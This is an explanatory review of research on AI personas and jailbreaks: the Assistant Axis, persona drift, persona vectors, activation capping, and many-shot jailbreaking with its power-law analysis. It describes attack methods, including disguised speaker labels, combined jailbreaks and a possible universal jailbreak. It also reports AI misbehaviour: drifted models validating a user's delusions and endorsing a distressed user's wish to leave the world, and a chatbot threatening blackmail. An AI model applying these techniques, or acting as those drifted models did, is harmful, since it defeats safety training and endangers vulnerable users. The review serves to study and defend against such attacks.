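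The essay argues that the Assistant describes the system far more accurately than Kennedy does. A model that believed it was Kennedy would find that it couldn't make a phone call or sign a check, and that it knew programming languages he had never seen. A model that believes it is an AI assistant finds the users and code interpreters it expects. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to such things, so it should favor the more accurate self-description. The essay predicts that a model told it was Kennedy and then trained on many coding tasks would probably stop believing it.

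That experiment would be a real test, but the existing debate relies on studies of the models' internals. According to the essay, these studies probably can't settle the debate. A man who came to believe he was Jesus would presumably still use the same brain to represent the world, so features shared by the Assistant and Kennedy don't prove that the two have the same standing.

Another reader pointed Marks and colleagues to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant until it resembles no character from pre-training. They accept that their account could become less useful as post-training grows. Their impression was that it had stayed as useful during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they had no measurements to support this.

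### From playing a villain to being one

Jailbreaks seem to support a simple argument about what a model is really like. A prompt brings out villainous text that it didn't teach the model to write, so the model must have kept the behavior through safety training. If it kept the behavior, it is disposed to behave that way, however it usually behaves.

Prompts that only describe a character bring out villainous text that the prompts don't contain, at least in the models that Shah, Lu and their colleagues tested. When a prompt includes 256 harmful answers, the model may learn some of the behavior from them.

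It is less clear what the model has kept after safety training. It may have kept knowledge, such as how ransomware works, a readiness to help when someone asks in the right way, or just the general ability to write people unlike the Assistant. *Simulators* notes that the plans GPT-3 wrote for its smuggler didn't come from any particular text, so a model can compose a new villain from ordinary parts. Training that removed all those parts would also damage the model's ability to follow a crime novel or recognize a fraud.

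Keeping a behavior doesn't imply being disposed to it. A model has the capacity for a behavior if some prompt makes that behavior likely. It has a disposition, in the sense the argument needs, if the behavior is likely in the situations where the model is normally used, including those where nobody has asked for it. One successful prompt shows that the model has the capacity but doesn't settle whether it has the disposition. Andreas's network could write like a believer in A almost on command without believing A. The same reasoning would also imply that a model that plays a villain on request is usually disposed to act like a saint too, since it will usually play a saint on request as well.

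When users provoke a chatbot into threats and abuse, the episode shows that the base model can produce unpleasant characters, but Shanahan and colleagues think it is a mistake to see it as "revealing an entity with its own agenda". Someone who believes in the shoggoth will disagree, but a jailbreak can't prove that such an entity exists, because both the shoggoth and the operating system would produce a villain when asked for one.

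Bad behavior is better evidence of a bad disposition when the prompt doesn't call for it. Dubiński and colleagues produced such behavior by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, although nothing in the prompt called for a villain. None were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip. The coin-flip test, which also checks for a leaning that nobody requested, found an aversion to harm in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results are better evidence of disposition than a response to a DAN prompt, though we can't infer much about other models from either.

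The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a successful jailbreak shows safety training partly failed, though it doesn't show that the model is malicious. A model that reliably helps criminals when told to play one has a real disposition to comply with that kind of prompt, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Safety training was supposed to remove that disposition.

For many purposes that failure is all that matters. Working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether they come from an assistant, a fictional chemist or a character called DAN. A developer worried about misuse needs to know what a model can be made to produce. The model's disposition matters more when the developer is worried about what it will do unprompted, for example while running a company's computer systems without supervision.

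Role-play can do real damage. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, someone it defrauded would take little comfort in knowing it was only playing a part. The developer's description of the Assistant is short, and a long conversation can gradually override it without the user meaning to assign a new role. When Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that it had threatened them with blackmail and declared its love for them. Many films and novels feature machines that turn on people to avoid being shut down, and a conversation that resembles one of those stories could be enough to prompt the model to play that role.

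## Where the default character sits inside the network

If a conversation can replace the Assistant with another character, we should be able to detect the change in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts and character traits seem to correspond to *directions* in this space. The more strongly a text expresses a trait, the farther its points lie in that trait's direction.

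Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that corresponds to being the Assistant. They used the three models they had already tested with persona prompts: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Mapping 275 characters

The researchers started with 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts telling the model to be that character. The researchers combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which different characters would answer differently, to get 1,200 answers per role. One question is what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 default answers, either with no system prompt or with one telling the model to respond as itself.

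Another language model judged how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't take it on. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get a *role vector*. They made a separate vector from answers in which the model played along but still called itself an AI, so some roles had two. Each model ended up with between 377 and 463 role vectors.

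The researchers then ran *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Although there were hundreds of characters, just four directions captured 70% of the variation between them in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either end, so among these ten it is extreme only on the first.

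Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and got a similar result, with *conscientious* and *calm* at one end of the first component and *flippant* and *bitter* at the other. This is some evidence that the result doesn't just reflect the choice of roles, though a list with fewer ghosts and bards might have produced a different first component.

They defined the *Assistant Axis* by a simple subtraction:

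Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the role vectors

The second term includes only answers given fully in character, so the axis points from the average played character toward the default Assistant. The axis is close to the first component, but the researchers recommend the subtraction because the first component may mean something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component didn't clearly separate the Assistant from other characters. An answer's *projection* measures how far its activations extend along the axis. A high projection means that the model is close to its default.

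### Pushing a model along the axis

A direction can correlate with Assistant-like answers without helping to cause them. *Activation steering* tests whether it has a causal role by adding a vector along that direction to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the model's weights. Adding a larger multiple of the vector shifts the activations further, and subtracting it shifts them the opposite way.

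Lu and colleagues first tested steering on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models typically accepted the role but still identified themselves as AIs. Models steered away from the Assistant took on other identities more often. For example, when Qwen was told to be a secretary and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but when steered it called itself Evelyn Carter. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose regardless of the question.

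The second test used the same 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which had worked about two thirds of the time or more. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. The models seldom refused and usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks. Some steered answers missed the point of the question. Qwen, playing a hacker who wanted to avoid detection, recommended multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. That advice is safe, but the steering may have made the model worse at understanding the request.

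Such side effects are common. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a steering vector can damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and that both the intended effect and the damage vary sharply with the layer and strength of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviors it tested, steering one significantly changed the other. Much of this came from one trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A fall in harmful answers therefore doesn't show that the Assistant Axis represents only harmlessness.

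Steering toward the Assistant also reduces harmful help with another jailbreak and in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, gave Qwen 3 32B a well-known persona prompt called AIM in nine languages. Steering cut the rate of clearly useful harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%.

### What was there before post-training

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the axis by giving Gemma's base model the in-character answers written by the chat model and recording the activations. The role vectors were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model can tell these characters apart, which we would expect of a good predictor. It is weaker evidence that the axis existed before post-training, because both models were processing the same text, in which the character was already obvious.

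The researchers used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the phrase called for a self-description, the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

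The direction was therefore already associated mostly with helpful people before post-training, which presumably added the association with being an AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that directions for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous were informative both during pre-training and after post-training. These results support Marks and colleagues' claim that developers build the Assistant largely from characters the model had already learned.

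### Drift without an attack

A model can move along the axis without being asked to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call *persona drift*. They had three language models pose as users and hold conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. Conversations about coding kept all three target models near their default. Conversations about writing mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved the models well away from the Assistant, whichever model posed as the user.

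The user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next answer well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it explained only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. A model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, which differs from the slow slide that "drift" suggests. The model moved farthest when users disclosed distress, asked for a distinctive voice, or pressed it to stop hedging and describe its inner experience. Part of this shift could come from the subject matter rather than the model's character, since a conversation about grief uses different language from one about code.

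In some cases the drift accompanied serious harm. A simulated user told Qwen that their family was worried about their theories of AI consciousness, and Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. Llama gradually presented itself as the close companion of a user in distress, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

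The finding about coding may not extend to long sessions in which a model works as an agent. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from two coding tools. They copied the conversation at various points and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. An automated judge scored how Assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with the filler. For example, they would name a favorite language instead of saying they had no preferences.

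This change of manner is much less serious than giving harmful answers, and its measured size depends on the judge. The main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points over all 57 sessions, but the consensus of two judges showed no drop distinguishable from zero. The drop also varied widely between models. In tests from September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

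### How distance relates to harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the default makes a model more dangerous. They opened each conversation with one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, 2,750 openings in all, and measured where the answer fell on the axis. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first answer was farther from the Assistant. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model gave harmful answers.

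The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default Assistant character, but much of its behavior after that depends on its new character. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. Farther away, they were common for some characters and uncommon for others. For example, the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

### Persona vectors

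A direction for one specific trait could help to tell an angel from a demon. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find one, which Lu and colleagues adapted for their roles. Given a trait's name and description, a program generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The model responds to both sets, and the *persona vector* is its average activation when it shows the trait minus its average when it doesn't. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) later applied essentially the same method to 53 traits.

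Anthropic checked the vectors by using them to steer two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the evil vector made the models write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

The researchers could also use the vectors to predict which character a prompt would bring out. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured how active the matching vector was before the model began to answer. The vector for evil was more active on the prompts that later got evil answers, so the prompt had already moved the network toward a character before the answer began.

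We would expect this if a persona prompt works by selecting a character. However, prompts that encourage evil also tend to describe it, and the vector might partly reflect the description. A harder test would use prompts that bring out a trait without mentioning it. The method also works better for some traits than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that these scores rose with the level of a trait a system prompt asked for, but only weakly for hallucination.

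Anthropic also used the vectors while fine-tuning a model on data that would normally give it a bad trait. Adding that trait's vector during training and removing it afterward left the model with less of the trait than it would otherwise have had, and with little or no loss on a knowledge test. As in Tan and colleagues' account of inoculation prompting, training changes the weights less toward a trait when something else already supplies it.

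### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including the ones that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which intervenes only when a model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the axis, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, and subtracting −6v raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

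In this form, the "cap" is a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and reserves "cap" for an upper limit.

The researchers tried many settings on Qwen and Llama. The best ones applied the limit at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the default Assistant's average position. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%. These jailbreaks had worked so often before that a 60% reduction would still leave more than a quarter of them successful. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

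The result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to evaluate it. They also didn't test attackers who knew about the cap and tried to get around it. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction writing or harmless role-play, the abilities that seem most likely to suffer when a model is kept from leaving the Assistant character.

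A threshold set in English also works badly in other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis in each of 31 languages. Its similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random error can't explain most of the difference between the Swahili and English axes, although nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state was already below the English threshold, so the cap would alter answers that didn't need correcting.

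### How loosely post-training ties a model to its default

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model toward one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. Some of the best support for this comes from capping. With the same weights and the same jailbreak, a model often gives a harmless answer if capping keeps its activations near the default. Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to depend on the model staying in a region that a prompt can move it out of, which is what we would expect to see inside the network if training had suppressed the harmful behavior.

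Role-play on request is weaker evidence than unrequested drift, since developers train models to follow instructions, including requests to play a ghost. A model can also return to its default after leaving it, so the default evidently attracts it. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its projection returned to the normal range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

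A model playing a role may still be partly the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant, assigned personas and story characters in Gemma-3-4B. In the middle layer of the three they studied, the Assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the personas but only seven with the story characters. Artificially activating certain features could bring the Assistant back during a role-play. The four personas were a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so we can't assume that the villains used in jailbreaks keep as much of the Assistant.

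Danilov and colleagues also found that role-play and storytelling share an immersive state. The default Assistant sometimes entered this state when a user expressed strong emotion, which matches the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

The axis also measures only part of the Assistant character. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along it after a coding session, the model's projection onto the axis recovered, but its answers became slightly less Assistant-like. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction probably misses part of the character, some of which may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

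The conclusion is well supported for the three models they studied, which were much less capable than frontier models and ran without extended reasoning. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 in the coding sessions suggests that the strength of the tie varies a great deal between models, at least for manner.

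## The many-shot jailbreaking experiments

Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples instead of a character description. The prompt contains dozens or hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request.

### From a few shots to hundreds

Two groups published few-shot versions of this attack in 2023. Rao and colleagues called theirs few-shot hacking in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, and Wei, Wang and Wang called theirs the in-context attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) note in *PANDAS* that such attacks typically use 8 to 16 shots. According to *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), ten shots raised the in-context attack's success rate on the open model Vicuna from 1% to 87%.

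Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for malicious requests were nearly 70,000 tokens long, or roughly 300 tokens per shot. The 4,000-token context windows of early 2023 could fit only about 13 such shots.

Developers had good reasons to enlarge the context window. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that putting hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt, instead of a few, significantly improved performance on a wide variety of ordinary tasks. Anil and colleagues tested whether a longer context also makes a jailbreak stronger.

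### How the experiment worked

The researchers first needed many harmful answers, which a safety-trained model would mostly refuse to write. They used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote about 10,000 questions that break large AI companies' usage policies and answered them without refusing. The researchers manually checked 200 questions from each of four categories. An attacker could get similar material from an open model without safety training.

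To build a prompt, they shuffled the question-answer pairs, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and put the real request at the end. They tested three kinds of bad behavior:

- **Malicious requests.** The user asks for help with something like a disinformation campaign or a weapon, and the assistant in the shots always helps.
- **Malevolent personality questions.** These are yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the assistant gives the answer that fits the trait.
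- **Insults.** The user asks one of 568 harmless questions, for example about Cantonese opera, and the assistant replies with abuse.

The simpler of the two measures was the share of harmful answers. Claude 2.0 judged the replies to malicious requests, with about a dozen labeled examples of refusing and complying in its prompt. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. It therefore detected refusals well, but it didn't grade whether a harmful answer was correct or useful to a criminal.

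The other measure was the NLL of a harmful answer written in advance, averaged over many questions and many selections of shots. It takes little compute, because a single pass over a long prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it. The tenth answer follows nine complete exchanges, so its NLL is a nine-shot measurement, and the hundredth answer's NLL is a 99-shot measurement. Users couldn't get these probabilities from Google's models, so the researchers left those models out.

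### Results on the models of 2023

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. This table gives the percentage of malicious requests that got a harmful answer:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
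| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Claude 2.0 would have looked almost immune in a test that stopped at eight shots. Anil and colleagues say the attack doesn't work at all with five shots and works consistently with 256. These figures fit the claim about five shots well, but "consistently" is generous, since most violent or hateful requests still failed at 205 shots, the highest number in their detailed results.

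The researchers also report that the rate of harmful answers did not plateau up to nearly 70,000 tokens, which is true of three categories. For discriminatory requests, the rate rose by 31 percentage points between 64 and 128 shots but by only 3 between 128 and 205. The paper has no error bars, so we can't tell whether this slowdown is real. The researchers say they preferred to show the same trend on several datasets rather than measure one precisely.

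Insults were much easier to bring out. About eight shots made Claude 2.0 abusive in more than half of its replies, and 256 shots raised the rate above 90%. One possible reason is that a harmless question, such as one about opera, doesn't trigger a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Shah and colleagues' persona prompts also brought out offensive opinions more easily than help with difficult crimes.

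The researchers gave the psychopathy questions to five models from four companies (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). Around 128 shots were enough for all five to adopt the behavior, and their rates of psychopathic answers approached 100%. Claude 2.0 did the same for narcissism, Machiavellianism and two other traits.

These rates are less alarming than they look. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would give the psychopathic answer half the time, and a "yes" doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The result is useful mainly because it covers models from four developers, so the weakness can't come from one company's training method.

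In all three settings, the NLL of harmful answers fell along a power law as the number of shots grew. It was already falling at shot counts where the table shows almost no harmful answers.

### Shots on other topics

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have examples of it to put in the prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested whether shots on other topics would work. When they made deceptive requests with shots only from the discrimination category, the attack failed. But it worked about as well with shots from every category except deception as it did with shots on deception itself.

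The examples therefore don't have to match the request if they are varied enough. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for any request.

Deception was a favorable case, though. When they repeated the test with each of the four categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack in most of them, but the attack still improved steadily as they added shots. The failure with narrow shots also comes from a single pairing of topics, so it doesn't show how much variety an attacker needs.

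### Changing the labels

The repeated labels for user and assistant make a many-shot prompt easy to spot, so the researchers tried disguising it by swapping the two labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". They tested this only on insults. The changes affected how likely an insult was at the start but had little effect on how quickly that likelihood rose with more shots. The disguised prompts seemed to work better than the standard ones, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels.

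The network's activations help to explain this. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary conversations to find the direction that separates the assistant's label from the user's. Unlike the Assistant Axis, which distinguishes between characters, this direction distinguishes between speakers. The researchers then replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label came to line up with the role it stood for, so the model had identified from the conversation which speaker was the assistant.

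The basic attack needs API access, but if any consistent pair of speaker labels works, an attacker could instead put an invented dialogue inside an ordinary message.

A later experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that the real role labels matter more than this. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the researchers assumed that the company running the model strips out the real labels, so an attacker has to invent some. With the longest prompts they could use, 28 to 48 shots, removing the real labels was enough to eliminate the jailbreaks in three of four datasets.

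The two studies agree on insults, the only behavior for which Anil and colleagues changed the labels. There, additional shots lowered the NLL on Llama as quickly with invented labels as with real ones. But on the three sets of harmful questions, the NLL fell more slowly with invented labels, so Anil and colleagues' result may not extend from insults to dangerous requests.

### Adding another jailbreak

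Attackers can also combine many-shot prompts with other attacks. Anil and colleagues took the forced friendly opening described by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt and added it to every shot and to the final request. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, this raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length. An attacker who combines the two methods needs fewer shots, so a small context window offers less protection than it appears to from the table.

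Combining many-shot prompts with a near-gibberish string was less successful. The string made harmful answers far more likely when there were no shots, but had much less effect in long prompts. The researchers suspect it worked only at a particular position in the text. When they searched for a new string with ten shots already in place, the new string's effect did not depend strongly on the number of shots.

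### The HarmBench replication

Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments because the code, the data and most of the models are proprietary. A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. They used 200 requests and took the shots from other models' answers in HarmBench's published results. They again targeted Claude 2.0, one of the most resistant models on the benchmark, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

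With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier method, PAIR, which uses another language model to write and revise the jailbreak, succeeded on 2%. Jailbreaks written by people never worked on these requests, and neither did asking directly.

That zero is far below the 61% that Shah and colleagues measured for persona prompts on Claude 2, but many of their questions were harmless without the persona, so the two tests probably measured different things. The comparison between 31% and 2% is more reliable because both attacks were tested on the same benchmark.

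Adding other jailbreaks raised the success rate to about 40%. Shots from the same category as the request also helped, especially in short prompts. This is compatible with the earlier result on deception, where narrow shots failed when they came from the wrong category.

Success rates varied between categories, but the researchers warn against treating a low rate as evidence of robustness. The categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest requests in HarmBench and so supplied the fewest shots. The researchers call their work an unofficial replication, and it was not independent of the original team, but it shows that the attack works with public data and a different judge.

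### Replications on newer models

Before publishing in April 2024, Anthropic briefed other AI developers and added mitigations to its own systems. Developers of later models have therefore had a chance to defend against the attack.

Ma and colleagues ran the plain attack on open models released between May and December 2024, using 520 requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had specifically trained to resist attacks that use long prompts, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests with no shots, 31.9% with 32, 45.0% with 64 and 41.9% with 128. Qwen2.5-7B's rate never exceeded 11.0%. GLM-4-9B's rate rose from 1.4% with no shots to 34.2% with eight, then hardly changed. These figures count an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

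The attack still worked on some of these models, but not all of them showed the steady rise that Claude 2.0 did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found similar differences on HarmBench as they increased the number of shots from 32 to 256. The attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, while the rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also about 10%, though the paper is inconsistent about how many shots its main comparison used.

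HarmBench rates include some requests that a model would have answered anyway. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 26% of HarmBench requests with no shots. The increase on AdvBench, from under 1% to 45%, is therefore much better evidence of the shots' effect.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) pose the strongest challenge to Anil and colleagues' account in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on 50 requests that the models refused when asked directly, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again only near the maximum length. Shots on diverse topics did not consistently work better than shots on one topic. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text could work.

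Most of these tests also included an instruction that gave the model a role and encouraged it to misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The main experiments therefore tested a persona prompt followed by a lot of text, which is a different attack from the one Anil and colleagues studied. These results don't establish that prompt length matters much more than harmful examples in many-shot jailbreaking generally.

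The disagreement about diverse topics could also arise because Kim and colleagues took their shots from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on harmful material the model hasn't seen before. If so, attackers would find it harder to carry out in practice, because they would have to keep producing new examples.

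Models that reason at length before answering seem to resist many-shot attacks better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried these attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which hadn't been trained against them. Fewer than 5% of attempts to get harmful help succeeded. The rate reached 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, but many of those requests were ambiguous, since asking how people once did something can be legitimate.

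They also used shots with wrong answers to make the models fail at arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack succeeded. Longer prompts made the attack stronger, but at any given length, its success rate fell toward zero as the model spent more time reasoning. More reasoning didn't clearly help against the past-tense requests.

The few-shot attacks of 2023 have also become much less effective. *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, which studied GPT-5.4, concludes that developers have hardened frontier models against prompts containing a few plainly harmful examples, but not against prompts that present the same task in a different form.

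## The power law, and what safety training does to it

A developer can use Anil and colleagues' power law to estimate how many shots would make a harmful answer likely, based on the negative log-likelihoods of harmful answers after short prompts. Repeating the measurement after more safety training shows how much the estimated number of shots has changed.

### The formula

For a prompt with n shots, Anil and colleagues give the average NLL of a harmful answer as

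average NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets how high the curve starts. With one shot, n^(−α) equals 1, so the average NLL is C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as shots are added. If α is 0.5, four times as many shots halve C·n^(−α). K is the part of the NLL that would remain no matter how many shots the attacker used.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(average NLL) = log C − α · log n

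On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, this equation gives a straight line with slope −α and intercept log C, which is its height at one shot. A larger α makes the line steeper. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off toward K.

For answers several sentences long, K can't be zero, because a model couldn't predict the exact wording with certainty however many examples it was given. A straight line can still be a good approximation over the range researchers test.

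Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the chance of a harmful answer with no shots, but this isn't strictly correct, because the formula gives an infinite NLL at zero shots and a logarithmic axis has no zero. They also tried a *bounded power law*, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which is finite at zero shots and was more accurate for small numbers of shots. However, it has an extra adjustable number, n_c, and that would help almost any curve fit better.

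### Why the slope matters more than the start

Suppose an invented model has C = 7, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and an attacker wants to lower the NLL of a harmful one-word answer to 0.7, a probability of about 50%. That requires 7/√n = 0.7, so the attacker needs 100 shots. The table shows how the number of shots changes if the developer alters the curve.

| Change (invented numbers) | C | α | K | Shots needed |
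|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Double C | 14 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| Halve α | 7 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Double C and halve α | 14 | 0.25 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Raise K to 0.7 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No number is enough |

Doubling C lowers the one-shot probability of the harmful answer from about one in 1,100 to one in 1.2 million, but the attacker can make up for this by using four times as many shots. Halving α leaves the one-shot probability unchanged, but the attacker then needs 100 times as many shots. A one-shot test would therefore show a large benefit from doubling C and none from halving α. If α were zero, extra shots would have no effect.

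Raising the start of the curve therefore only delays the attack. Flattening the slope could stop it, and raising K far enough would too. Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective defense has to do one or the other.

### What ordinary safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during post-training. They tracked insults during supervised fine-tuning, and both insults and deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. In each case, training raised the intercept, so harmful answers were less likely when the prompt had few shots. It did not lower the exponent, and additional shots kept raising the probability of harmful answers as before.

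Reinforcement learning can also change how random a model's choices are in general, which would alter the NLL of any fixed answer, harmful or not. The researchers checked this by adjusting the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. The best adjustment undid only a small part of the intercept's rise during reinforcement learning, so a general change in randomness can't explain most of it.

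The paper says that training *decreases* the intercept in one figure caption, but that training increases it in the main text. The main text is right for these graphs, which plot NLL, because NLL rises as an answer becomes less likely. The caption would be right for a graph of the answer's probability.

### Training against the attack itself

Ordinary safety training may include few long prompts full of bad examples, so the researchers next trained models on many-shot attacks directly. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with 1 to 10 shots in which the questions and answers could each be harmless or harmful. The final question could also be either, but its target answer was always good, even when every earlier assistant turn was harmful. They then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots.

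The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same, whether the prompts paired harmful answers with harmful questions or with harmless ones. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

The researchers also measured how likely the model was to give a good answer after a series of good answers. The slope of this curve approached zero as training went on, because the model had learned to give good answers without examples. It had not learned to disregard bad examples, even though the training data rewarded disregarding them.

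For reinforcement learning, the researchers used an early version of a smaller Claude 2.0 model. They replaced the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. The model sometimes produced harmful answers to these attacks, which the training penalized. Again, the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed. Increasing the share of attacks to as much as half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

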